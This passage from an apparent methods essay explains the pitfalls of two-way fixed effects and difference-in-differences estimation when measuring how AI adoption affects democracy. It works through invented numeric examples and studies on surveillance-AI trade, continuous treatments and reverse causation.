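4. Average the group-by-year effects, using weights that the researcher chooses and reports.

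In the original example with only E and L, E's effect in year 2 is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. We can't estimate either country's effect in year 3, because that would require a country without a strategy in that year, and there isn't one. The method therefore recovers only one of the three effects, and we can't estimate the true average of 2.

The data do show that E's effect in year 3 is 3 points larger than L's, because E's score is 3 points higher that year and they started level. The effects could be 4 and 1, as they are here, or 1 and −2 if all scores would have risen by 3 points anyway. Borusyak and colleagues prove more generally that, with no untreated units left, parallel trends and no anticipation can't determine the level of the long-run effects.

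An event-study regression would still produce an estimate for E's second year by assuming that L's effect in its adoption year equals E's effect in its own. In the original example the estimate is 4, which is correct only because those two effects are equal. If L's effect were 3, the estimate would be 2.

With N in the data, the method recovers all three effects, 1, 4 and 1. The software guide *Why not two-way fixed effects* recommends reporting such separate estimates alongside a named average, such as an average by time since adoption, by group or overall. In the example, the average effect is 1 in the year of adoption and 4 one year later. The 4 comes from E alone, because the data end before L's second year. If the first governments to publish AI strategies were also the most capable, the estimates for later years would describe capable governments, and the apparent growth in the effect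 could be partly due to a change in which countries are included.

When countries adopt a policy in different years and never reverse it, De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's own estimator captures only the effect in the year of adoption. It would be a poor choice for studying AI strategies if their effects build up over several years.

### Predicting the missing outcomes

Borusyak and colleagues instead use imputation, which fills in the missing outcomes with predictions. They first estimate the country and year constants from untreated observations only, including the years before adoption in countries that adopt later. The sum of the two constants predicts what each adopter would have scored without the treatment. They subtract this prediction from the actual score to get each effect, then average the effects.

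Suppose that untreated scores fall by 2 points a year and E starts at 70. The fall is visible in N, and in L before it adopts, so E's predicted scores without treatment are 68 in year 2 and 66 in year 3. If E actually scores 69 and 70, the effects are 1 point in year 2 and 4 points in year 3.

Imputation is often more precise than Callaway and Sant'Anna's method because it uses all the years before adoption, while theirs uses only the last of them as its baseline. In the tax rebate study, confidence intervals from de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's method were about 50 percent longer than imputation's, and those from Sun and Abraham's were 2 to 3.5 times as long. Imputation is guaranteed to be more precise only if a country's random errors in different years are unrelated, which is unlikely for democracy scores. Simulations by Borusyak and colleagues suggest that it generally remains more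 precise when errors are related.

The 2022 survey explains that using all earlier years as the baseline also has a drawback. If adopters' outcomes were already drifting slowly away from those of other countries, a longer baseline adds more of that drift to the estimate. A longer baseline does reduce the bias if adopters instead reacted to the treatment shortly before it began.

### Checking a regression that already exists

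A reader with the data can check a published TWFE study without adopting a new method. Jakiela proposes two checks.

The first is to regress the treatment indicator on the country and year constants and look at the remainders, which are the adjusted X values from the example. The weights are proportional to these remainders, so any treated country-year with a negative remainder has a negative weight. This requires only the adoption dates, so a researcher can do it before collecting outcome data.

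The second is to test whether the effects are all the same. If they are, and trends are parallel, plotting the adjusted outcome against adjusted X gives a straight line with the same slope for treated and untreated observations. In the original E-and-L example, the slope is about −2.4 among the three treated observations and +1.4 among the three untreated ones, so a single constant effect doesn't fit. Jakiela warns that with real data the test may have too little statistical power to detect differences, so passing it doesn't prove that the effects are the same.

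De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille suggest dividing the absolute value of β by the standard deviation of the weights (scaled to average 1). The result is the smallest standard deviation of the effects at which the true average could be zero. For E and L it is 0.5 / 1.87, or about 0.27, while the actual standard deviation of the three effects is 1.41. With a ratio this low, even modest differences in the effects could explain the sign of β.

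### When TWFE is still a good choice

Negative weights are harmless if the effect is the same in every country and year. With all three effects equal to 1, β in the example is 1 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Jakiela describes the negative weights as a natural consequence of assuming one constant effect. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille add in their survey that if all adopters start in the same year and keep the treatment, TWFE gives the ATT even when effects differ and grow, because no adopter is ever a comparison for a later one.

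Many never-treated countries and many years of data before the first adoption also help prevent negative weights. Borusyak and colleagues show that, in a panel with no gaps, no weight is negative if and only if never-treated countries have, in total, at least as many observations before the first adoption anywhere as eventual adopters have untreated observations from then on.

In an invented AI example, the data start in 2010, the first of 72 adopters publishes a strategy in 2017, and adopters average four untreated years from 2017 on. The second count is then 72 × 4 = 288. Each never-treated country adds 7 observations to the first count, so 42 of them are enough to rule out negative weights. The weights can still be very unequal, as with E, L and N.

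Rüttenauer and Aksoy simulated 2,000 units over 15 periods, with about half of the units never treated. When the effect was constant, TWFE was unbiased, and its estimates varied slightly less from one simulated dataset to the next than those from Callaway and Sant'Anna's and Sun and Abraham's methods. When effects grew over time, the estimate from a TWFE regression with a single treatment indicator was off by 28 percent of the true average effect, and by 37 percent when late adopters also had half the effect of early ones. When effects rose and then faded, the estimate was 32 percent too high.

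Much of this error disappeared when Rüttenauer and Aksoy replaced the single indicator with an event study. When effects grew over time but were the same for early and late adopters, the TWFE event study did as well as the newer methods. When effects differed between the two groups, its estimates were slightly too low in the last years. Rüttenauer and Aksoy conclude that the error comes mainly from fitting one number to an effect that changes over time. They also cite Chiu and colleagues' large reanalysis of political science studies, in which most results stayed qualitatively the same under imputation. However, Rüttenauer and Aksoy's simulated panel is much larger than any panel of countries, and half of its units were available as clean comparisons throughout. Negative weights are more common when the treatment comes in degrees, as with an AI readiness score.

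### The newer methods still assume parallel trends

Suppose that E's score would have risen by 1 point in year 2 even without a strategy, because a new government had lifted restrictions on the press. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method still compares E's rise of 1 with L's change of 0 and estimates an effect of 1, though the true effect is 0. Imputation gives the same wrong estimate, because it predicts E's score from a year before the new government took power and from countries without a new government.

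In one of Rüttenauer and Aksoy's simulations, treated units had a time trend only 12.5 percent steeper than that of the others. The error was about 96 percent of the true effect for Callaway and Sant'Anna's and Sun and Abraham's methods, 126 percent for imputation and 142 percent for TWFE. Growing or uneven effects caused much smaller errors in TWFE, of 28 to 37 percent. In another simulation, units anticipated treatment, so their outcomes fell in the two periods before it. The error was then about 92 percent for the first two methods, 70 percent for TWFE and 47 percent for imputation, so a newer method can do worse than the one it replaces.

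Adding countries that never adopted an AI strategy removes negative weights and makes long-run effects estimable, but countries that still had no strategy in 2023 are probably poorer on average and have weaker administrations than those that did. Their democracy scores may well have been on a different path for reasons unrelated to AI. Rüttenauer and Aksoy suggest using countries that adopt later as the comparison where possible, since they are likely to resemble the early adopters more. But these countries eventually adopt too, so they can't be used to estimate the effects that take longest to appear.

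## What can be estimated when every country has some AI?

The methods in the previous section compare countries that have an AI strategy with countries that don't have one yet. Most AI measures don't allow this comparison because they are doses, amounts that vary by degree. In the study of illicit financial flows, for example, every country in the sample had an adoption score above zero. Even a score of zero would only mean that a country was at the bottom of the index's scale. Scores also fall sometimes, and few countries start with the same score.

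Researchers can still learn something from panel data when every country has some AI, but they have to choose which effect to estimate, and some effects require much stronger assumptions than others. Comparisons between countries also miss any effect AI has on all of them at once.

### A dose and a little more dose

Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, separate two effects that are identical when a treatment is either on or off. The effect of a dose is the difference between a country's outcome at that dose and its outcome with none. The effect of a small increase in dose, which they call a causal response, is the difference between the country's outcome at one dose and at a slightly lower one.

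A government asking whether AI has weakened its courts needs to know the total effect of the AI it already has. If it is deciding whether to buy more, it needs to know the effect of a small increase, which can be very different. For example, a country's first online tax service may help citizens greatly, while its fourth may do nothing.

Suppose no country has any AI in year 1. In year 2, some still have none, some have a dose of 1 and some have a dose of 2. Under parallel trends, a difference-in-differences between the dose-1 and untreated countries gives the effect of dose 1 on the countries that received it. The same comparison for the dose-2 countries gives the effect of dose 2 on them.

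It is harder to learn what a little more dose does, because that requires comparing the dose groups with each other. Here is an invented example in which scores would not have changed at all without AI:

| Group | Effect of dose 1 | Effect of dose 2 | Actual dose | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-dose countries | 3 | unknown | 1 | 3 |
| High-dose countries | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The high-dose countries gained 2 and the low-dose countries gained 3, so the comparison gives 2 − 3 = −1 for one more unit of AI. But the high-dose countries would have gained only 1 at dose 1, so the extra unit helped them by 1 point. Callaway and colleagues show that the difference between two dose groups always has two parts:

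difference = (effect of the extra dose on the high-dose group) + (high-dose group's effect at the low dose − low-dose group's effect at the low dose)

In the example, this is (2 − 1) + (1 − 3) = 1 − 2 = −1. They call the second part selection bias. It could easily arise with AI. If poorer governments adopt a little AI and gain a lot because they had no digital services before, while richer governments adopt more and gain less, a regression may make more AI look harmful even though every government benefited from all the AI it adopted.

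Ordinary parallel trends doesn't rule this out. It holds exactly in the example, but it only concerns what would have happened without AI. To interpret the −1 as an effect, we need what Callaway and colleagues call strong parallel trends, the assumption that the low-dose countries' outcomes show how the high-dose countries' outcomes would have changed at the low dose. For this to hold in the example, the high-dose countries would have had to gain 3 at dose 1, instead of 1. The assumption restricts how much the effects of AI can differ between countries that chose different amounts of it.

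We can't test the stronger assumption by checking trends before the treatment, because the assumption is about outcomes with AI, and before AI arrives we only see outcomes without it. Callaway and colleagues say the assumption may be implausible in many applications and don't recommend adopting it routinely.

In a study cited by Callaway and colleagues, researchers noticed the same problem when estimating how rising share prices affect household spending in different regions. They point out that if households in poorer regions spend a larger part of each extra dollar, a rise in the stock market could increase spending equally in rich and poor regions. A comparison of the regions would then find no effect, although households everywhere spent more.

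Estimating a different effect doesn't necessarily avoid the parallel trends assumption. *Difference-in-differences with stochastic policy shifts of a continuous treatment* (Jetsupphasuk, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines effects in terms of policies that shift the doses units receive. Estimating these effects still requires a parallel trends assumption for each dose, although it has to hold only among units with similar background characteristics.

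### What the single coefficient mixes together

The TWFE coefficient on an AI score depends on how many untreated countries are in the sample. Take the example above and add countries with no AI, whose scores don't change:

| Untreated countries | Dose-1 countries | Dose-2 countries | TWFE coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | −1 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | +1 |

AI has the same effects in all three rows. The coefficient changes because it is a weighted average of two comparisons, as *Two Margins in Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Yu, 2026) shows. The first is the slope among treated countries, here −1. The second is the difference between treated and untreated countries divided by the average dose, here 2.5 / 1.5, or about 1.67. With seven countries in each group, the weights are 1/4 and 3/4, so the coefficient is −0.25 + 1.25 = 1. Adding untreated countries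 gives the second comparison more weight.

In practice the difference can be large. Callaway and colleagues re-analysed a study of a 1983 reform of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. The reform ended a subsidy for hospitals' labour costs. A hospital's dose was the share of its patient days that Medicare covered, and about 15 percent of hospitals had a dose of zero. Leaving those hospitals out shrank the TWFE coefficient by 78 percent, although dropping them couldn't have changed how the reform affected the others.

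They compared all the affected hospitals with the unaffected ones and estimated that the reform raised the ratio of capital to labour by about 18 percent, which is about 50 percent more than the comparable TWFE estimate. They also estimated how the ratio responded to a small increase in exposure. The response was large at low levels of exposure and slightly negative at most others, so a single slope describes this reform badly. The negative responses also made them doubt that strong parallel trends holds.

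Yu applied the decomposition to fracking in 402 US counties, where the dose is a score for how promising the local geology is. Four years after drilling began, employment in drilled counties had risen by about 5 percent relative to counties without drilling. Among counties where drilling started in the same year, one more point on the score was associated with about 2.9 percent more employment. The continuous-dose regression gave about 1.1 percent per point, but most of that came from the difference between drilled and undrilled counties, so it should not be read as the effect of slightly better geology.

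The two comparisons also rest on separate assumptions, neither of which implies the other. Employment in drilled and undrilled counties had already been diverging before drilling (p < 0.001), which casts doubt on the 5 percent estimate. Yu found no sign that earlier trends were related to the score among drilled counties (p = 0.322), but this doesn't rule out selection bias. The estimates also became less certain when Yu allowed for related errors among counties over the same shale formation. The confidence intervals for the averages over the first three years and over the next two then both included zero.

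In the fracking data, 44 of the 73 counties with a dose of zero had no score, and whoever prepared the data had filled in zeros. Removing those 44 counties raised the estimated employment gain in the third and fourth years after drilling began from about 4.4 to 5.3 percent. An AI index that gives zero points to governments that publish no information would likewise make countries look untreated when their AI use is unknown.

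Callaway and colleagues recommend first choosing which effect to estimate. For the overall effect of having any AI, a researcher can ignore how much AI each country has and compare treated with untreated countries. To see how effects differ by dose, the researcher can estimate a separate event study for each dose group. Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, in *Event-Studies with a Continuous Treatment*, did this with the fracking data by splitting the drilled counties at the median score. Employment in the low-score counties showed no clear change until three years after drilling began, when it was about 2 percent higher. In the high-score counties, the effect grew from 2 percent after one year to 7 percent after four. Because the two groups contain different counties, the gap between their effects includes any selection bias.

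### When no country is at zero

Without untreated countries, parallel trends alone is not enough to estimate even the effect of a dose. In the example above, only the −1 would remain. *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences in Heterogeneous Adoption Designs without Stayers* (de Chaisemartin, Ciccia and colleagues, 2022) studies this situation in a setup where no unit has the treatment in the first period and all units have some of it in the second, in different amounts.

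Measures of generative AI use fit this setup better than most AI indices. Few people used chatbots of the current kind before ChatGPT, so a researcher could treat every country's dose in 2021 as roughly zero and take the share of people using chatbots in a later year as the dose. An index that also counts broadband and older software has no such near-zero baseline.

In this setup, the TWFE coefficient is a weighted sum of the effects per unit of dose. Each country's weight is proportional to its dose times the amount by which that dose exceeds the average. Countries with below-average doses therefore get negative weights, even when all countries start in the same year. In the example, the effect per unit is 3 in the low-dose countries and 1 in the high-dose countries. Their weights are −1 and 2, so the coefficient is (−1 × 3) + (2 × 1) = −1.

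De Chaisemartin and colleagues offer three ways forward.

**Use countries near zero as controls.** If some countries have very low doses, their changes are close to what would have happened without AI. The method fits a line through the low-dose countries, extends it to a dose of zero, and uses the value there as the change without treatment. Then

effect per unit of dose = (average change − change at a dose of zero) / average dose

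In an invented example, the average share of people using chatbots rises from 0 to 30 percent, and democracy scores fall by 4 points on average. If the fitted line predicts a fall of 1 point at zero use, the estimate is (−4 + 1) / 30 = −0.1 points for each percentage point of use.

This needs a lot of data, because only a few units determine the value at zero. In simulations by de Chaisemartin and colleagues, with doses spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a true effect of 1.67, the standard error of the estimate was 1.23 with 100 units and 0.54 with 500. A study with 100 countries would therefore usually fail to distinguish even this effect from zero. They also judged the estimator too imprecise to use on real data from 103 US industries, where they were studying the effect of removing the threat of higher tariffs on Chinese goods.

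They also provide a test of whether any units have doses near zero. It divides the square of the lowest dose by the difference between the squares of the two lowest doses. A ratio above 19 rejects the hypothesis that some units are near zero at the 5 percent level. With few countries, the test can fail to reject even when the lowest dose is well above zero. If the lowest chatbot shares were 10 and 12 percent, the ratio would be 100 / 44, or about 2.3, so the test wouldn't reject, although few people would describe 10 percent as almost no AI.

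**Researchers can test whether the regression is good enough.** If the effect per unit of dose doesn't vary systematically with the dose, TWFE gives the right average effect per unit, and changes in the outcome lie on a straight line when plotted against the dose. De Chaisemartin and colleagues test for this straight line. When some units have doses near zero and parallel trends holds, a straight line also implies that the effect per unit doesn't vary systematically with the dose. If the data pass both this test and a test of earlier trends, a researcher therefore has some reason to trust TWFE.

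When no country has AI use near zero, we can infer much less about AI's effect from a straight-line relationship. Suppose that chatbot use is between 20 and 80 percent in every country, and that chatbots lower each country's democracy score by 4 points regardless of how many people use them. Plotting the change in score against chatbot use then gives a perfectly straight line with a slope of zero, so the TWFE estimate of the effect is zero.

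**Put limits on the effect.** A researcher can assume a largest and smallest plausible effect per unit, and work out which average effects are consistent with the data. In the simplest case, the width of the resulting range is

(largest − smallest plausible effect) × lowest dose / average dose

The range is narrow only if the lowest dose is small compared with the average. De Chaisemartin and colleagues tried this on a study of NTV, at the time the only Russian television channel that the government didn't control. Across the 1,938 subregions in the data, the share of people who could receive it ranged from 28 to 91 percent and averaged 58 percent. The TWFE estimate was that going from no access to full access raised the vote for SPS, an opposition party that NTV supported, by 6.65 percentage points. But four of the five voting outcomes failed the straight-line test, and 1,020 subregions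 had negative weights.

They then assumed that full access could change the SPS vote by at most 13 points in either direction, about twice the original estimate. Under that assumption, the average effect could be anywhere from −2.9 to +10.0 points, before allowing for sampling error, so the data couldn't show whether the channel helped the party. Estimates of AI's effects are likely to have similarly wide ranges once a substantial share of people in every country use it.

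A researcher can get a single estimate by assuming a formula for how the effect per unit changes with the dose, for example that it rises or falls in a straight line. In the tariff study, this method broadly confirmed the TWFE results, which pointed to job losses. In the Russian study, its estimates were much noisier than the TWFE estimates and sometimes very different. The formula also has to describe doses below any in the data, so a small change to it can change the estimate a lot.

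### Doses that keep changing

All of this assumes that countries start from the same dose, but AI scores already differ in the first year of any panel and then move up and down. Treatments like this are common in other fields too. *Treatment-Effect Estimation in Complex Designs under a Parallel-trends Assumption* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2025) reviews the 100 most cited papers that the *American Economic Review* published from 2015 to 2019. Of the 26 that used TWFE, 18 had treatments of this more complicated kind.

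One method estimates what would have happened if a country had kept its first-year dose of AI throughout. It compares a country whose dose has changed with countries that had the same first-year dose and whose dose hasn't changed yet.

Suppose we grade countries' AI use from 0 to 5 (another invented example). Country K moves from 2 to 3, and its democracy score falls by 1. Country M stays at 2, and its score doesn't change. Country H stays at 4, but its score falls by 1 because of surveillance systems it bought years ago. Comparing K with M gives an estimated effect of −1, which is correct if K would otherwise have changed as M did. Comparing K with H gives 0, but H is a poor comparison because its fall is a delayed effect of AI. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfoeuille (2022), in *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects*, show that comparing countries with different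 starting levels of treatment essentially requires that past treatment has no effect on current outcomes and that effects don't change over time. Neither condition is likely to hold for institutions.

If K then moves from 3 to 5, its dose is 1 above the starting level in the first year and 3 above it in the second, a total of 4 extra grade-years. If K's score is by then 2 points lower than M's path implies, the effect is −2 / 4 = −0.5 per grade-year. This averages the effects of current and earlier AI, which the method can't separate without further assumptions. The method also drops K from the estimates if its dose later falls below 2, because the comparison with a constant dose of 2 would then mix the effects of more AI and less AI and could have the wrong sign.

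The choice of method can change the conclusion. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille re-analysed how the number of newspapers in US counties affected turnout in presidential elections between 1868 and 1928. In 1868, counties had between 0 and 33 newspapers. A TWFE regression that included both current and past numbers suggested that past newspapers raised turnout and current ones did little. Their estimates suggest that current newspapers mattered more, but to separate the two effects they had to assume that each county's effects stay the same over time. In an earlier paper, they found that US bank deregulation had very persistent effects on growth in credit and house prices, whereas with the original study's method, the effects on credit had vanished quickly.

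With AI, the main difficulty is finding countries like M. The method fails if every country has a different starting score or if every country's score changes in the second year, and both are normal for an index with decimals. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille give the example of rainfall, since no place gets exactly the same amount two years in a row.

One way around this is to count countries whose scores barely move as unchanged. In their survey, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfoeuille describe estimators that do this and adjust for the starting dose. The researcher has to choose the cutoff. In Zakharkina's data, a typical country's readiness score was about 2.5 points from its own four-year average, so a cutoff of 2 points would put many countries in the comparison group, and some of the remaining "changes" could be noise. A researcher could instead sort scores into a few broad bands, but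 then a move from 39 to 41 may count as a change while a move from 31 to 39 does not. The quality of the scores therefore matters even more here than in an ordinary regression.

### What AI does everywhere at once

Some of AI's effects may reach every country in the same year. For example, if chatbots make convincing false news stories cheap to produce, people might trust real news less everywhere, including in places where few people use chatbots. If trust falls by the same amount everywhere, the year constants remove that change along with the effects of recessions and other world events, even though it is part of the effect the researcher wants to estimate.

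In this invented example, P and Q are the only two countries. Each extra point of a country's own AI raises its democracy score by 0.2, and each extra point of average AI across the two countries lowers both scores by 0.5.

| | Country P | Country Q |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in its own AI score | 3 | 1 |
| Effect of its own AI | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Effect of the world average, which rises by 2 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
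| Change in democracy score | −0.4 | −0.8 |

P's AI rose by 2 points more than Q's, and the change in its democracy score was 0.4 higher, so TWFE gives 0.4 / 2 = +0.2 per point. This is exactly the effect of a country's own AI. But AI made both countries less democratic, because the worldwide rise in AI lowers every score by 0.5 per point. A one-point rise everywhere would therefore change every score by 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

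Both numbers are correct, but they apply to different questions. With 100 countries, one government that raises its AI score by a point raises the world average by only 0.01, which reduces its gain by 0.005. Its net gain is 0.195, so +0.2 is nearly the right number for a government acting alone. If all 100 governments follow this reasoning and raise their scores by a point, each ends up 0.3 worse off. A report that uses the +0.2 to claim that the spread of AI has been good for democracy would get the sign wrong.

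Macroeconomists call this the missing intercept problem. If a government spends more in some regions than in others, comparing them shows how much better the regions with more spending did. But if the central bank responds by raising interest rates, every region slows, and the comparison misses this. The shared effect ends up in the regression's constant, or intercept, along with everything else that affected all the regions at the time.

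Adding the world average of AI to the regression doesn't solve the problem, because the average is the same for every country in a given year, so the year constants already account for it completely. Leaving out the year constants lets other worldwide changes bias the estimate. In the example, a regression with only country constants gives −0.2 per point, but it would give −0.6 if a pandemic had also lowered both scores by 1 point. Replacing the year constants with the world average would recover the −0.5 in the original example, but would give −1.0 with the pandemic.

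A researcher could relate the year constants to the world average of AI, but a five-year panel has only five year constants, and anything else that rose steadily over those years, such as social media use, would fit them about as well. A longer panel would supply more year constants, but other steady trends could still be hard to tell apart from AI.

The more honest option is to state an assumption about the shared effect and show how the conclusion depends on it. If s is the effect of a one-point rise in the world average, the total effect of a one-point rise in every country is 0.2 + s, which is positive if s is above −0.2 and negative if it is below. A researcher who thinks s is between −0.1 and −0.6 would put the total between +0.1 and −0.4. Readers who disagree about s can then calculate their own total without redoing the regression.

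Researchers can also model how AI produces the shared effect. They might assume that it works only through false news, estimate from experiments how much exposure to false news lowers trust, and combine this with data on how much more false news people see because of AI. The result depends on every step, including the assumption that no other channel matters, but critics can check each step separately, which they can't do with a year constant.

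### Effects that cross borders

When a shared effect is the same size in every country, TWFE can still estimate the effect of a country's own AI. A spillover that affects some countries more than others can bias that estimate.

In an invented example, country X builds surveillance tools, its AI score rises by 10, and its democracy score doesn't change. Country M buys the tools from X, and its democracy score falls by 3. Country Z buys nothing, and its democracy score stays the same. If the AI index measures AI development, the AI scores of M and Z don't change, so both serve as comparisons. Their average change in democracy score is −1.5 and X's is 0, so the regression estimates that AI raised X's democracy score by 1.5 points, or 0.15 per point of AI score. In fact, the tools had no effect on democracy in X and harmed it in M.

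This is a realistic problem for AI because companies in a few countries build models that people use almost everywhere. A development score assigns the AI to the country that built it, while the democracy index records the consequences where people use it. A usage score would be better, but it still wouldn't capture false stories that people in one country generate with AI and readers in another country see, because those readers don't need to use AI themselves. In the surveillance trade that the Taipei Times article described, the country that builds the AI also differs from the country it affects.

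A partial remedy is to model who is exposed to whom. The researcher chooses a weight for each pair of countries, for example the share of M's surveillance tools that comes from X, and calculates each country's exposure as the weighted sum of other countries' AI scores. The regression becomes

Y_it = βX_it + θE_it + α_i + γ_t + ε_it

where E_it is the exposure and θ is the effect of one more point of it. If M gets all its tools from X, M's exposure rises by 10 and Z's by 0. The equations for the three countries then give β = 0 and θ = −0.3, which are the true values.

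These estimates depend on accurate exposure weights. Suppose Z had secretly bought half as many of the tools through a reseller and lost 1.5 points as a result, but the researcher still recorded its exposure as 0. The same regression would give θ = −0.15 and β = +0.15, halving the estimated harm and making X's AI look beneficial again. Surveillance contracts are often secret, so errors like this are likely. Even with correct weights, exposure isn't random, because governments choose what to import.

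Exposure must also differ between countries. If people in every country use the same chatbot to the same extent, exposure rises equally everywhere and the year constants absorb its effect, which brings back the missing intercept. Researchers would need a source of unequal exposure to the same technology, such as how well it works in each country's main language. Designs based on such differences need their own assumptions.

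## Does AI change institutions, or do institutions decide who adopts AI?

A government's institutions affect which AI systems it buys and when it publishes an AI strategy. If a loss of democracy leads governments to adopt more AI, a regression will find a negative link between AI adoption and democracy even when AI does not harm democracy.

In an invented example, AI has no effect on democracy, but governments add half a point of AI for every point of democracy their country loses. They also adopt AI for unrelated reasons. If this unrelated adoption and the change in democracy each have a variance of 1 across countries, the variance of AI is 0.5² + 1 = 1.25 and its covariance with the change in democracy is −0.5, so β = −0.5 / 1.25 = −0.4.

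Reverse causation occurs when a country's institutions affect whether it adopts AI. Confounding produces a similar result when something else changes both AI adoption and institutions, such as a new president who buys AI surveillance cameras and closes newspapers. Country and year fixed effects remove neither problem, because both involve changes that happen in some countries and not in others.

### Evidence that institutions shape adoption

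The most direct evidence comes from the trade in surveillance AI. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 export deals from 2008 to 2021. In autocracies and weak democracies, the chance of importing surveillance AI from China was about 7 percentage points higher (standard error 4) in years when unrest was one standard deviation higher. With a separate time trend for each country, the figure was about 9 points (standard error 5). They found no such increase in mature democracies, or in imports of other advanced technology from China. Imports weren't unusually high two years before the unrest, so they probably didn't cause it.

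The Taipei Times article reported that these imports coincided with weakening electoral institutions. Both may reflect a regime's pursuit of political control. Beraja and colleagues found a similar, though noisier, decline in autocracies and weak democracies that imported American surveillance AI during unrest, which fits this explanation. The article's comparison of later democratization rests on only six countries that became consolidated democracies, 1 of 21 heavy importers and 5 of 23 light importers. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 19 percent of the time.

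Whether regime type itself determines who buys AI is more disputed. Unver and Ertan (2022), in *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, used three datasets on AI trade and concluded that regime type drives American AI exports but not Chinese ones. The average numbers of deals in the data of Beraja and colleagues look much the same at first:

| Importing countries | Deals from China | Deals from the US |
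|---|---|---|
| Mature democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Autocracies and weak democracies | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Democracies are richer on average and buy more advanced technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared each exporter's AI sales with its sales of other advanced technology, and adjusted for income. After these adjustments, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies (standard error 10), while the American figure was close to zero. Wealth could explain most of the American pattern in both studies, and Unver and Ertan name income per head and military spending as two of the strongest determinants of US exports.

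The finding about unrest matters more for a panel regression than this dispute does. Country fixed effects remove much of the influence of regime type, which differs mostly between countries and changes slowly, but they don't remove the influence of unrest that comes and goes within a country.

Democracy may also affect people's willingness to accept AI. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, combined a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's 0-to-10 democracy index. Each extra point on the index was associated with 0.133 points less acceptance of AI, or 0.046 points less after they adjusted for demographics, income and AI literacy. The pattern held when they replaced the 2024 democracy scores with those from 2017, before the recent AI boom. This is good evidence that AI's recent effects on democracy don't explain the link. It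 does little to rule out confounding, because most countries' scores change slowly and anything related to democracy in 2024 was probably related to it in 2017 too. Kiss and Rosa-García make no causal claim. Online survey panels could also reach a more urban and educated public in some countries than in others.

Capable states may also publish AI strategies earlier, because a strategy requires officials who understand the subject and ministries that can agree on a plan. Canada, China, Finland and Japan were among the first to publish one, in 2017. More than 80 countries published strategies between 2017 and mid-2025, according to *Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026). A researcher could test whether capable states published earlier by regressing the year of publication on a measure of state capacity from before 2017.

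Even if capable states did adopt AI first, the direction of the bias is unclear. Their institutions may be steadier, which would make AI's estimated effect look better than it is. But many of them are long-established democracies near the top of the index, where scores have more room to fall than to rise, and this would make the effect look worse.

### Evidence that AI shapes institutions

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) makes a strong case for the other direction. It uses generalized synthetic controls to study technology transfers from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in a global sample. This method estimates trends from countries without transfers, uses the years before each transfer to measure how closely the recipient followed those trends, and predicts what would have happened in the recipient without the technology.

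One study found that Huawei technology facilitates digital repression in autocracies but found no effect in democracies. Its outcomes include internet shutdowns, filtering and punishment for online posts, all of which network equipment can plausibly help a government carry out. The difference between regimes is also plausible, since democracies are more likely to have privacy laws and institutions that punish violations.

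However, an autocrat who decides to crack down and signs a Huawei contract in the same year would produce the same result, and the method can't predict that decision from earlier trends. Separating the contract's effect from that of the decision to crack down would require a design such as a natural experiment, in which the timing of contracts doesn't depend on the government's plans.

AI and institutions may each affect the other. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest a feedback loop between AI and political institutions, and Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues suggest that AI readiness and state capacity reinforce each other. If each point of AI also lowered democracy by 0.2 points in the example at the start of this section, the regression would give −0.56, nearly three times the true effect.

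### Why a one-year lag doesn't settle the order

The common practice of regressing this year's democracy score on last year's AI score doesn't rule out reverse causation, because a government may adopt AI to prepare for political changes it already plans. For example, a government that intends to suppress protests at the 2024 election may buy cameras in 2023.

A hidden cause that persists over time creates the same problem. Suppose a ruler's desire for control raises AI purchases by one point and lowers democracy by one point, 80 percent of that desire carries over from one year to the next, and AI itself has no effect on democracy. Regressing democracy on the same year's AI purchases gives a coefficient of −1. Using the previous year's purchases gives −0.8, so the lag removes only a fifth of the error.

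The lagged coefficient would be zero only if the desire for control in one year were unrelated to that desire in the next. Bellemare, Masaki and Pepinsky (2017), in *Lagged Explanatory Variables and the Estimation of Causal Effect*, call this assumption "no dynamics among unobservables" and point out that researchers can't test it. According to *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (2025), even weak dynamics could produce substantial bias in their simulations.

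Lagging purchases by a year can also hide a real effect. If a surveillance system lowers the score in the year of purchase, or only five years later, last year's purchases may have little relation to this year's change in the score.

Some researchers run the lagged regression in both directions. *AI and Inequality paradox* (Herrero, 2026) does this for 86 countries from 2000 to 2023, using a panel vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from past values of all the variables. Greater income inequality was associated with less AI research in developed countries and more in developing countries. In developing countries, more AI research was also associated with greater inequality in the short term. This two-way link could mean that inequality and AI research increase each other, but a commodity boom that raised top incomes first and university budgets a year later could also produce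 it.

### Controlling for things AI changes

Income is a natural control variable because rich countries adopt more AI and have different politics. But AI may itself raise income, and controlling for income removes that part of its effect. If AI lowers a democracy score by 2 points directly and raises it by 1 point through higher income, its total effect is −1. A regression that holds income fixed gives −2, but a government deciding whether to adopt AI needs to know the total effect.

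The problem gets worse when something unmeasured affects both income and democracy. In this invented example, a quarter of countries have both AI and a reforming government, a quarter have only AI, a quarter have only a reforming government, and a quarter have neither. A reforming government adds 4 points to a country's democracy score, but neither AI nor income affects the score. Income grows fast in countries with AI, a reforming government or both.

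| AI | Reforming government | Income growth | Change in democracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fast | +4 |
| Yes | No | Fast | 0 |
| No | Yes | Fast | +4 |
| No | No | Slow | 0 |

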